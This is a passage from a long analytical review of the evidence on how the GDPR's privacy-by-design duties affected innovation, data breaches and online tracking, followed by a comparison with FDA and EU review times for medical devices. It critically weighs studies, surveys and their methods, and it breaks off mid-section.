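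Data protection authorities often enforce the up-front duty in Article 25 of the GDPR after the fact, because many cases begin with a leak or a complaint. They disagree about whether they may act earlier. Some have applied Article 25 before any processing took place, while others hesitate to find a breach unless the controller has already broken one of the law's other principles. Most avoid saying which safeguard would have been good enough, so developers who read the decisions can learn that a design failed but seldom what to build instead.

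### What the studies measure

Almost every study of the GDPR's economic effects measures the effect of the whole law, not of Article 25 alone. The law's consent rules, deletion rights, breach notices and higher fines began to apply to the same firms on the same day as Article 25, so a difference-in-differences comparison cannot separate their effects. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed the evidence on innovation and found that nobody had systematically tested which of the law's mechanisms do the most harm. They also knew of no research that systematically links the burden of compliance to innovation.

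The studies also provide only indirect evidence about speed, because they count code changes, apps, sales, investments or opinions rather than measure time to market. Most of their data come from 2018 to 2021, when many firms were still changing products designed before the law applied. Reworking a ten-year-old database to allow deletion is the kind of late compliance work that data protection by design is supposed to prevent. Figures from those years may therefore exaggerate the burden on products designed under the law from the start.

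### Code changes and developers' accounts

The evidence closest to daily development work comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) compared 15,731 pull requests that mentioned the GDPR, from the code-hosting site GitHub, with the same number, drawn at random from the same projects, that did not. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers discuss and check before they accept it.

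| Median per pull request | Mentions the GDPR | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 57 | 19 |
| Lines of code deleted | 7 | 4 |
| Files changed | 4 | 2 |
| Separate commits (saved steps) | 2 | 1 |
| Comments | 1 | 1 |
| Days until accepted or closed | 418 | 1.8 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but Franke and colleagues class the effects as small. The last row shows why medians alone can mislead. Its test result implies that a randomly chosen GDPR change would stay open longer than a randomly chosen other change in somewhat under 60% of cases, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The medians can still be more than a year apart if many changes close within days and many others stay open for years, because a modest shift can then move the median from one group to the other. The times are also in calendar days, so they may include periods when nobody worked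 on the code.

The comparison shows that GDPR changes are somewhat larger than ordinary ones. It doesn't show how much the law slowed a project, because the ordinary changes include trivial corrections, and many of the GDPR changes would not have existed without the law. Franke and colleagues say their study is descriptive and does not measure cause and effect. They also doubt that the results apply to commercial software, whose makers face the penalties more directly.

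The same researchers surveyed 56 open-source developers, of whom 41 said that the GDPR had affected how they develop software. One wrote "we lost a complete year to be ready". Another described long exchanges with lawyers who struggled to interpret the law, and added, "We have to change our design many times". Eleven found handling personal data hardest to get right, and ten named the vagueness of the requirements. Some answers support working on privacy early. A developer who had cared about privacy long before the GDPR called the extra effort "quite minimal", and another said that the law had drawn attention to gaps in logging and access controls.

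These answers illustrate how delay can arise but are weak evidence of how common it is. Three-quarters of the respondents answered a call on Twitter or Reddit that offered a chance to win a gift card. The researchers also emailed 333 GitHub users, but only 14 replied. Developers with a grievance were probably more likely to take part.

Interview studies that Franke and colleagues cite report similar findings. Developers told Alhazmi and Arachchilage that they lacked familiar techniques and useful guidance, and that their employers did not prioritise privacy. Sirur and colleagues found that large organisations were confident they could comply, while smaller ones struggled with the breadth and ambiguity of the rules. In a small 2019 study by Martin and colleagues, start-ups reported more mixed effects. Some had abandoned products or lost access to data, but others had found new customers for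 privacy and compliance tools. The restrictive effects were less visible than the stimulating ones and often affected socially questionable products.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never launched

In the best-known study of abandoned products, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) recorded which apps they could find in Google's Play Store each quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019, 4.1 million in all. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until the autumn of 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. The number on offer fell by about a third within a year, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

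The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use, so few people missed them. The fall in new apps may matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and so the law stopped successful apps as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate from these figures that the value of apps to consumers would eventually fall by 32%. They stress that this estimate leaves out any gain in privacy.

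They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This survey comes closest to counting dropped projects, which average launch times leave out. It missed developers who had already quit, so the true shares may be higher. But some developers may have blamed the law for apps they would have dropped anyway.

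Because the GDPR covers any app with European users, the study has no proper control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the averages ranged from 38% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law had effects everywhere, but something other than the GDPR could have produced the same figures.

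Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google itself caused the fall in the number of apps on its Play Store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would soon have to meet a minimum technical version, and it then removed many that nobody had updated. This was the store's first clean-up on such a scale in ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in a single day in late March 2018, well before the GDPR applied, and by another half a million by the end of April. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no similar collapse. Its total stayed level in the quarter when the law took effect and then declined by about a tenth, much as it had been doing before. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so the GDPR was a weak reason for developers elsewhere to abandon their apps.

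Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies, but only ones they dated to early 2017 and late 2019, too early or too late to explain the spike. They also pointed out that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, were about twice as likely to leave in the quarter after the GDPR took effect (30% against 16%). This fits their explanation, but it also fits Kollnig and Binns's view that Google was removing apps that used personal information without a privacy policy.

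Joel Waldfogel, a co-author of the app study, answered critics in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022). He accepted that Google had done some cleaning up of its app store, but said that the loss of existing apps mattered little compared with the apps that never launched. He added that Apple's store had also lost apps and gained fewer new ones. His co-author Kesler lists the study as a working paper dated 2023.

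Waldfogel has a point about new apps. Launches on Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, and a purge by Google can't explain that. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's changes to its search and review systems discouraged new apps, but those changes would also affect only one store. The GDPR remains a plausible cause, as does any other change that hit both stores at once, such as a crowded market. Martin and von Grafenstein think the objections cast serious doubt on the study. The fall in launches is well documented, though its cause is unproven. The claim that the law drove out a third of all apps is unreliable.

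### Innovation in German firms

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), in *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, avoid some of these problems by using a comparison group inside the regulated area. They used a German innovation survey that follows the same firms over time, and compared results from 2011 to 2017 with those from 2018 to 2020. Because the GDPR applies to practically every firm in Germany, they identified affected firms from managers' own reports that data protection rules had helped or hindered their innovation. They matched each of these firms with similar firms that reported no effect, and adjusted for changes in each firm's innovation spending.

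They found no significant change in total innovation output, measured by sales of new products and savings from new processes. But the share of sales from incremental innovations (products new to the firm but not to the market) rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical innovations (products nobody had sold before) fell by 0.9 points. Small and young firms, service firms and firms that sell to other businesses accounted for most of the shift.

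Blind and colleagues think that the law forced firms to reorganise their data more thoroughly, and that this exposed ways to improve existing products. The work also used up resources that firms could have put into new products. If so, the GDPR ended some hesitation, as the speed argument predicts, but not about developing entirely new products. Martin and von Grafenstein offer a less favourable explanation, that firms may simply have altered old products to make them lawful, and the survey may have counted these changes as innovations although customers would not pay more for them. This would explain why even firms that said the law had hampered them sold more incremental innovations, by 1.6 points on average.

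The study's weak point is how it sorts firms. A manager whose ambitious project failed may be more likely to say that data protection had affected innovation. The firm would then be in the affected group because its project failed, even if the law didn't cause the failure. Matching reduces this problem but can't remove it. The study also covers only the first three years and includes no data on how long any product took to develop.

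### Investment and cloud use

Start-ups often need outside money before they can launch a product, so a fall in funding could delay or prevent launches even if the compliance work is small. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise three studies of venture capital. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 22 to 25% relative to the United States and to earlier trends. The average deal shrank by up to 34%. Young firms and firms that depend on data lost most, and American investors accounted for the drop.

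These large drops are relative to investment elsewhere. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, but more slowly. As explained earlier, the comparison by Jia and colleagues also overstates the loss if funds shifted investment from Europe to the United States. Researchers would have to track each fund's investments to find out how much of the gap this explains.

Demirer and colleagues measured data use directly from the records of a global cloud-computing provider. By 2020, European firms were storing 26% less data with the provider and using 15% less computing power than American firms, relative to the trends before the GDPR. The researchers concluded that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20%. Their method assumes that the GDPR made storing data more expensive relative to computing, so firms switched from storage to computing.

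Martin and von Grafenstein reject this assumption because the GDPR regulates all processing, including computation. They also find it odd that storage fell most, by 40%, among manufacturers, which have less reason than software or service firms to hold personal data. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could explain much of the gap in cloud use. European demand for cloud services still quadrupled between 2018 and 2022. The study is therefore weak evidence that the GDPR slowed the use of data, and the 20% figure is unreliable.

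### What German companies say in surveys

Surveys of companies produce the highest numbers, and their results depend heavily on who asks and how. Bitkom's *Data Protection in the German Economy* (2026) reports on telephone interviews with 603 firms of at least 20 employees in the summer of 2025. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, campaigns for changes to the GDPR. Of the firms surveyed, 97% called the effort of data protection rather high or very high, and 69% said it had grown over the past year. Most relevant to speed, nearly four in five said that introducing a new tool always triggers a new round of checks.

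When asked about their biggest challenges, firms chose that answer from a list and could pick as many as they liked. The question did not cover how long the checks take, so a two-hour form and a six-month delay count equally. Many firms also agreed with favourable statements that Bitkom offered. For example, 67% said that the GDPR had improved data security in their company, and 58% that data protection gives legal certainty in developing AI.

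Earlier Bitkom surveys asked whether the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail, or kept firms from starting them, in the previous twelve months. In 2019, 14% of firms said yes. Martin and von Grafenstein report that the share was between 56% and 100% every year from 2020 to 2024, a trend they find worrying. A figure of 100% is hard to believe for a whole economy, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding by Blind and colleagues that total innovation output did not fall up to 2020.

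ZEW, a German economic research institute, asked milder questions than Bitkom and got less negative answers. In 2019, 35% of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, 40% saw no effect, and fewer than 5% said it had made innovation easier. In ZEW's 2024 survey of the information economy, 24% of firms said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. Bitkom's 2024 figure was 52%. Complaints grew in both surveys, but firms were also trying to use much more AI by 2024, so more of them could run into the rules.

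### How the evidence adds up

Martin and von Grafenstein began with Johnson's earlier review and looked specifically for evidence on innovation. They expected modest effects, and their working title was "Much Ado about Little?". They concluded that the GDPR has, on balance, a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe. But they say that most of the quantified effects are small and that the surveys don't show how large the negative effect is. Their strong conclusion therefore depends a good deal on surveys, accounts of individual projects, and the agreement among most kinds of evidence.

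Patents followed the same pattern as the German sales figures. The total did not change, but firms patented more compliance technology. In AI, EU companies shifted slightly towards methods that need less data. Their patents for such methods rose by 1.6%, those for data-intensive methods fell by 1.5%, and their AI patents overall fell by 1.1%. These figures end in 2021, before the generative AI boom, so they may be a poor guide to AI development now.

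The best example of a privacy mandate that saved time later comes from Cao and Kretschmer (2025), who found that the GDPR helped firms adopt AI. They compared large American financial companies five years after the law took effect. Those with a larger share of the European market, and so more exposure to the GDPR, had invested more in machine learning and had introduced more AI products that raised revenue. To comply, companies had to find, standardise and label their data, which is also necessary for AI systems. Companies often put off this work because it is expensive and disruptive, but the GDPR required it.

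However, the sample included only 11 companies. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that these are among the richest and most technically advanced firms in the world, and that the GDPR covered only their European business. They could use the law as a reason to modernise and still develop AI under looser American rules. A small European software firm lacks their budgets and their choice of jurisdictions. Firms that do more business in Europe may also differ in other ways that favour AI, and such a small sample can hardly rule this out.

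Some of the clearest accounts of lost time come from medical research, where the wording of the GDPR does not seem to be the only cause. A Scandinavian research group reported that over three years it "spent more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities". Researchers at a large German university hospital wanted to share data but ended up sharing very little, while Dutch and Austrian practice under the same law seems more supportive. In Finland, studies based on medical registries suffered after a 2020 national law on the reuse of health data, but not after the GDPR.

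The two reviewers disagree about the remedy. Martin, an innovation researcher, wants lawmakers to loosen the rules on collecting, using and sharing data, because he expects easing the paperwork alone to achieve little. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks that the GDPR already allows much of what firms and hospitals believe it forbids, and that legal uncertainty and Germany's cautious compliance culture cause much of the trouble. If he is right, the authorities could speed up development by publishing clear examples of acceptable designs, without weakening the law or waiting for a reform.

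## Whether the GDPR reduced breaches and tracking

The EU adopted the GDPR to protect people, so a full assessment should weigh its benefits as well as its burden on developers. Researchers have looked for improvement in data breaches, where someone steals, loses or exposes personal data, and in online tracking, where websites let outside companies follow visitors from site to site. Tracking is much easier to measure because anyone can load a web page and count the trackers on it, while a thief and the organization they stole from may both prefer to keep a breach quiet.

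### Stolen data on the black market

Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, counted the stolen data that criminals put online instead of relying on firms' own reports. SpyCloud, a security company, monitors the forums and Telegram channels where hackers sell stolen data or give it away to build a reputation, and records the source and size of each package. Frailey used 4,394 packages that appeared between January 2017 and November 2023. The study classed an organisation as regulated if it had its headquarters in the EU, if its privacy policy had a section on European law or, failing that, if it ran its website from a server in the EU. The monthly averages below are calculated from Frailey's totals.

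| Source of the package | January 2017 to May 2018 | June 2018 to November 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated organisations | 26 a month | 7 a month | −72% |
| Other organisations | 69 a month | 35 a month | −50% |

Packages from unregulated organisations halved, so the market, or SpyCloud's coverage of it, probably changed for reasons other than the GDPR. Relative to that decline, packages from regulated organisations fell by about 45%. Frailey then grouped the data by country and quarter and used a difference-in-differences model to adjust for lasting differences between countries and for conditions in each quarter. The estimated fall was 60%, with a margin of error from about a third to three-quarters. The fall was 54% in the first year and 61% after that. It was still 48% when Frailey excluded data after March 2020, in case the pandemic had distorted the figures.

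The total number of records on offer did not fall significantly. The central estimate is a 41% rise, but the plausible range runs from a fall of nearly 40% to a tripling. The packages that still appeared were larger, and after the first year a typical package from a regulated organisation held nearly 70% more records than expected from the comparison. Frailey (2026) reported the same pattern in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Market for Stolen Data*.

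Frailey's explanation is that hackers moved to larger targets. Suppose a small shop's customer data are worth €5,000 to a hacker and cost €4,000 to steal, while a large retailer's are worth €500,000 and cost €200,000. The law leads both firms to hold a quarter less data. It also leads the shop, which had almost no security, to install some, doubling the cost of an attack. The retailer already had good security, so attacking it costs only 10% more. Robbing the shop would now cost €8,000 and bring in €3,750, so the hacker leaves it alone. The retailer is still worth attacking, at a cost of €220,000 for data worth €375,000, so there are fewer breaches but the average breach is bigger.

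British survey data fit Frailey's account, in which small firms improved their security most. Organisations with fewer than 50 employees made up 95% of reported breaches in the 2017 survey and 48% in the 2022 survey, while the share of those with 250 or more rose from under 1% to about 24%. But in the same survey series, 96% of large organisations had changed how they operated because of the GDPR by 2019, against 62% of small ones. Frailey's account can be right only if the changes at small firms made more difference, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

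Counting packages can also overstate or understate a fall in breaches. Hackers may keep what they steal, and a victim of ransomware (software that locks or steals data until the victim pays) may pay to keep its data off the market. If the threat of a GDPR fine makes firms more willing to pay for silence, packages disappear even though the thefts continue. But buyers cannot inspect a package before they pay, so when low-quality packages disappear, buyers offer more and hackers sell data they would otherwise have kept. In one of Frailey's simulations, successful attacks fall by 70% but packages on sale fall by only 28%.

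There is fairly good evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of breaches whose data reach the market, but not that people are safer. Frailey acknowledges that individuals may be no better off with the same number of records in circulation. Frailey also could not count how many different people the records described.

### American firms under the GDPR

Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, compared American firms exposed to the GDPR with American firms that were not. After the law took effect, exposed firms invested more and became less likely to report a breach. According to the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, the sample had 1,013 firms and the difference was about ten fewer breaches a year, mostly hacking and malware. That kept up to 34 million records a year from leaking and saved firms between $205 million and $561 million in clean-up costs.

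The costs were much larger than the savings. In the week the law became enforceable, exposed firms lost 0.7 to 1.1% of their market value relative to the others, which the university estimates at $42 billion to $76 billion. Their sales also grew about six percentage points more slowly. Even if the savings lasted forever, they would be worth only $4 billion to $11 billion today at a 5% discount rate. This comparison leaves out what leaks cost customers.

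The finding on breaches is weaker than Frailey's for two reasons. First, the unexposed firms were in healthcare, banking and insurance, which already had strict data rules. If hackers targeted hospitals or banks more after 2018, exposed firms would look safer by comparison even if their security had not improved. Second, the data cover only reported breaches. Across the 62 breaches that Motoki and Pinto could study, share prices of exposed firms fell by up to 5.3% more in the days around the announcement. That gives managers a reason to prevent breaches, but also to decide that a borderline incident needs no announcement.

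### Notification laws in the United States

American laws requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their data seem to have had no such effect. Every state passed one between 2003 and 2018. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used the staggered dates to compare states with and without a law from 2005 to 2019. They found no change in the number of breaches or records exposed, even where the law let victims sue. Identity theft fell in the early years, as Romanosky and colleagues had found, but not over the whole period.

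Vaaler and Greenwood call this a precisely estimated null, meaning evidence that the effect is close to zero rather than a failure to detect one. That is reasonable for the number of breaches, where their figures rule out a fall of more than about a quarter. It is too strong for the number of records, where they treated any change smaller than almost sixfold as negligible and their figures cannot rule out a fall of 70%. Spillover also pulls the estimates towards zero. These laws protect a state's residents wherever the firm is, so a national retailer had to obey California's 2003 law when dealing with Californians, and states without a law may have benefited too.

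The American breach-notification laws generally let firms choose their own security and rely on embarrassment, lost customers and lawsuits after a breach to make them choose well. The GDPR also requires notification, but it adds a duty to secure data (Article 32) and the up-front duties of Articles 25 and 35, backed by large fines.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish a firm for a data breach. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the American home improvement chain. The researchers used 20 weeks of one bank's debit card records for 302 of its stores. At 188 stores, customers could easily switch because Lowe's, the main competitor, had a store within three miles. The other 114 had no rival that close. After the news broke, neither sales nor visits fell in the first group relative to the second.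 The sales figures are noisy, but the visits are precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 5%. This was one breach at one company, but if customers stay after a theft of that size, disclosure gives a firm little reason to spend more on security.

CNIL, the French data protection regulator, makes a similar argument for security standards in *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025). Having to report breaches cannot push a social network to improve its security, for example, if users have nowhere else to go. CNIL also uses a standard model of security spending to show how far firms may fall short. In the model, a firm that would lose €400,000 in a breach should spend €60,000 on security if it counts only its own losses. If the breach would also do €800,000 of damage to others, the best amount for society would be €177,000.

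CNIL's headline figure, though, covers only the effect of telling people about breaches, which it estimates has saved the EU between €585 million and €1.4 billion in identity theft losses. Companies keep 82% of that saving. For France the saving is €90 million to €219 million. CNIL calculated these figures by applying the reductions found in two earlier studies of notification laws, 2.5% and 6.1%, to survey estimates of what identity theft costs Europeans, not from an observed fall in identity theft after 2018. The 6.1% figure comes from Romanosky and colleagues, so if Vaaler and Greenwood are right that the early benefit did not last, most of the saving disappears. CNIL expects its total to be too low because it leaves out security standards, which it could not quantify.

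### Why official counts cannot settle it

Breach notifications to European authorities seem the obvious evidence on whether the GDPR reduced breaches. The *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026), by the international law firm DLA Piper, counts an average of 443 notifications a day in 2025, 22% more than the year before and the first marked rise after several flat years. A critic could take this rise as proof that the GDPR has failed.

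The general duty to report breaches began with the GDPR, so no comparable count of notifications exists from before 2018. Bloomberg Law's *Companies' Reporting of Cyber Incidents in EU Jumped in 2025* (2026) attributes the recent rise in notifications partly to more attacks and partly to new laws that require disclosure. A notification may concern anything from one letter sent to the wrong address to the records of millions of customers.

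Frailey found 480 packages from regulated organisations in five and a half years, and authorities received nearly that many breach notifications on an average day in 2025. Most notified breaches evidently never reach the black market, so even a 60% fall there would barely change the official total.

### Cookies and trackers

Tracking fell when the GDPR took effect, but the drop did not last. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supply them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. In the week after 25 May 2018, the sites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Sites then gradually took vendors back, and the number they used had returned to its old level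 by the end of the year, according to AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition in the Short Term, Study Finds*.

Hu and Sastry's *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) found a similar fall of more than 10% in the number of third parties on leading sites. But they found no lasting reduction in a year of cookies collected from the browsers of 16 people in Britain and China. They suspected that people were not using the choices the law gave them, though 16 browsers are too few to show much.

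Tracking returned to its old level after the GDPR, but the law may still have had a lasting effect, because tracking was growing elsewhere. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 EU and non-EU websites from May 2017 to December 2019, using data from real people's browsers. The number of trackers grew in both groups, but by the end EU sites had about four fewer each, or 15% fewer, than the comparison predicts. The law had its largest effect on trackers that collect and share personal data, and a much smaller effect on advertising trackers. The full effect may be larger, because the law may also have reduced tracking on the non-EU sites.

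The most recent measurement shows a wider gap. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) measured visits from ten countries to 525 globally popular sites. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when the visitor was in Germany or Spain than when the visitor was outside the EU. These visits did not involve clicking on cookie banners. On a sample of 36 sites visited from Germany, leaving the banner alone cut trackers by 48.5%, so someone who clicks "accept" to get rid of it loses much of the protection. The paper also cites many studies of sites that set tracking cookies before asking or kept collecting data after a refusal.

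This comparison is between places, not years, so it cannot show what changed in 2018. Yu and colleagues credit both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law that requires sites to get consent before storing or reading cookies they do not strictly need.

### Which part of the law did the work

Like the studies of innovation, these studies cannot separate the effects of the GDPR's design duties from those of its fines, its notification rules or the publicity around it. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that few of the law's rules were wholly new. The main changes were much higher fines and broader duties, under Articles 25 and 35, to build in protection according to risk. Either change could have led a firm to buy better security.

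The American evidence suggests that notification alone does little. But a European notification goes to an authority that can fine the firm, and that combination may work where a letter to customers does not. Publicity could explain a short burst of effort. According to figures cited by CNIL, the share of French companies that had updated their security procedures in the past year rose from 14.2% in 2015 to 18.3% in 2019, but had dropped to 12.1% by 2022. The fall in stolen packages did not fade in the same way, which suggests a more lasting cause than publicity.

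The best clue about design is what the stolen packages contain. If firms had collected only the data they needed, the packages should contain fewer kinds of data and a smaller share of personal data, but Frailey found no change in either. Perhaps hackers post only the kinds of data that sell, such as email addresses and passwords, and firms stopped collecting other kinds. Otherwise, the improvement probably came from the stronger security that Article 32 requires, rather than from systems that collect less data, which Article 25 was supposed to produce.

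## How long review before sale delays medical devices and their software

Under the GDPR, a company can launch an app and answer the regulator's questions later, but the maker of an infusion pump has to wait for permission before selling it. Regulators record the dates of the application and the decision, so researchers can measure this wait directly instead of inferring it from app counts or opinion surveys. Even so, published averages for moderate-risk devices in the United States around 2009 range from about three months to more than two and a half years, mainly because researchers measure from different starting points.

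### How a device reaches the American market

Before 1976 the FDA had little authority over medical devices. The Medical Device Amendments of that year and later acts sort devices into classes by the controls each type needs (Federal Register, 2012). Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which require the maker to register its factories, list its products with the FDA and follow basic rules on quality and labelling. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, also need special controls for their type, such as a performance standard or a required test. Class III devices, such as heart valves, sustain life or carry an unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA considers general and special controls insufficient for these devices, so they need premarket approval.

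For 510(k) clearance, the usual route for class II devices, the maker chooses a device already on sale, called the "predicate", to compare with its own. The FDA can ask for clinical data but often doesn't. An application for premarket approval, by contrast, must be based on clinical studies and give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016). If a study could put patients at significant risk, the maker also needs the FDA's permission to run it, called an investigational device exemption.

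A new type of device has no predicate, so the 1976 law automatically put it in class III, even if it posed little risk. Since 1997 the De Novo route has let the FDA place new types of device with low or moderate risk in class I or II instead. Until 2012 a company first had to submit a 510(k) and be turned down, but it can now apply directly. Each De Novo grant creates a new category, which rivals can then enter by 510(k) using the first product as their predicate (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

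The 510(k) is by far the most common of these routes. In fiscal year 2022, the FDA's device centre received 3,759 applications for 510(k) clearance, 77 for De Novo classification and 45 for premarket approval, according to AdvaMed (2023), the American device makers' association.

### Design controls

Medical device law also regulates how companies develop their products. Since 1997 the FDA has required design controls for class II and III devices and for some class I devices, including those that run on software. The maker writes down what the device must do, for example that a pump must sound an alarm when its tube is blocked. It then checks that the finished design meets each requirement (verification) and that the device works for real users (validation). It reviews the design at planned stages, controls later changes, and keeps records.

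This is a process standard of the kind Coglianese and Lazer described, because the maker must set its own targets and prove that it met them. On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced its own text with the international quality standard ISO 13485, plus some American additions, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Companies that sell in several countries can now follow much the same procedures in each.

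Design controls are the duty in device law closest to the early work that should save time later. But most measurements of delay start when the company contacts the regulator or applies, so they leave out much of the work that design controls add and any rework they prevent.

### When software is a device

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A program that calculates insulin doses qualifies, while one that books appointments does not. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of health software, including some that advises doctors. To be excluded, software that advises doctors must let them check the reasoning behind its advice and must not analyse medical images.

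The FDA loosened its reading of these exclusions in January 2026. It said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. It also widened the range of wearable sensors that companies can sell as wellness products without review. These products no longer wait for review, so they also drop out of the review statistics. If they would have been quick to review, the average review time for the remaining devices will rise even though no application takes longer.

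The FDA had earlier considered reviewing the developer instead of the product. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, the agency began a pilot programme in 2017 to speed up reviews for developers that could show organisational excellence. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a scheme.

In the EU, several dozen notified bodies, rather than a central agency, review medical devices before sale. A device that passes can carry the CE mark and be sold throughout the EU. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, demands more clinical evidence than the directives it replaced. Its Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if doctors use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. If such a decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, the software goes into class IIb, and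 if it could cause death or irreversible harm, into class III. Other software mostly stays in class I. Under the old directives, much diagnostic software was in class I, where makers certify their own products, so Rule 11 moved a large group of products from self-certification to premarket review.

### The wait around 2010

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) reports a survey of 204 American device companies about their dealings with the FDA and European bodies. The table compares the firms' averages with the FDA's figures for 2009.

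| Clock | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA figure, application to decision | 98 days | 284 days |
| Firms, first filing to clearance | 10 months | not given |
| Firms, first contact with the FDA to decision | 31 months | 54 months |
| Same or equivalent device in Europe, first contact to certificate | 7 months | 11 months |

The FDA's 98 days and the firms' 10 months can both be right. Suppose a company applies in January, withdraws in June at the reviewer's suggestion, applies again in September and gets clearance in December. The company has waited 11 months, but the successful application took three. The FDA's average also left out applications from 2009 that were still pending.

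The longer figures include much more than review. The 31 months come from only 15 firms that had talked to the FDA before applying, generally about a clinical trial. Surveyed firms said it took almost 14 months on average to get permission for a trial and 21 months to run the main one, which together could account for 35 of the 54 months for premarket approval. Most of those 35 months were spent gathering evidence. Any regulator that wanted a trial would have caused some of this delay, but European bodies often accepted less evidence.

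Two trade associations with a stake in the result, one for device makers and one for venture capital firms, supported Makower's survey and recruited most of the participants. Makower ran a device company and was a partner in a venture capital firm. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data and calculations but not the method. Of the companies that the venture capital association may have reached, 17% gave usable answers. Makower and colleagues accept that firms with complaints may have been keener to reply, but say others kept quiet for fear of FDA retribution.

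The FDA objected to the survey's methods in a 2011 letter to Congress. The head of its device centre later repeated the objection in testimony to the Senate health committee (HELP), but also acknowledged that the agency's own performance figures had been getting worse.

In *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), Goodall and Tom of the Boston Consulting Group took dates from public records and company announcements rather than relying on firms' memories. They found a European certification date for 172 of the 401 original premarket approvals from 2000 to 2011. On average, these devices reached the American market 43 months after the European one. The median was lower, at 35 months, because a few very long gaps pulled up the average. The gap grew from 38 months for devices approved in 2000–2005 to 47 months for those approved in 2006–2011.

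Slower review explains less than half of the 43-month American delay. Goodall and Tom put American review at about 20 months and European review at a little over three, a difference of 17 months. The other 26 months arose because companies applied later in the United States, for reasons like those in the earlier heart monitor example. Goodall and Tom say they could not separate company strategy from regulation. The evidence for the European review time is also weak, since it comes from a survey of 11 Californian companies about 46 devices.

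AdvaMed and its European counterpart Eucomed paid for the study, though the consultants say they worked independently. It covers only high-risk devices that eventually went on sale in both Europe and the United States, so it leaves out any that Europe certified but the United States never approved. For 130 of the 302 devices known to have been sold in both places, there is no gap on record, or only one for a different use, so the 43 months may not be typical of them.

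Two FDA officials replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that certification alone doesn't get a device to patients, because an insurer or health service must also agree to pay for it. Citeline's *FDA: Factoring In Reimbursement* reports that the officials counted both steps and found that Americans got innovative high-risk devices about as soon as patients in Britain and Italy, and sooner than those in France and Germany. The officials had their own agency to defend, but their argument is sound. If German insurers take two years to agree to pay, a quick European certificate helps a German patient less than the 43-month figure suggests.

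### Why the first device of its kind waits longest

Ariel Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014) avoids most of these problems by comparing companies that faced the same regulator and the same legal standard. It uses American device approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compares the first product in each new category with the next company's product in that category. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where the first to apply had the advantage.

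Stern found that the delay had little to do with reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. The FDA, for example, approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that shocks a failing heart back into rhythm, in 1983. From 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* explains that the first devices under the new code waited longer, although the reviewers had known the basic technology for 15 years.

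What mattered was whether the FDA had published what it wanted to see. After it issued formal guidance on the contents of an application and on how it would judge them, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%. FDAnews gives Stern's estimates for particular devices:

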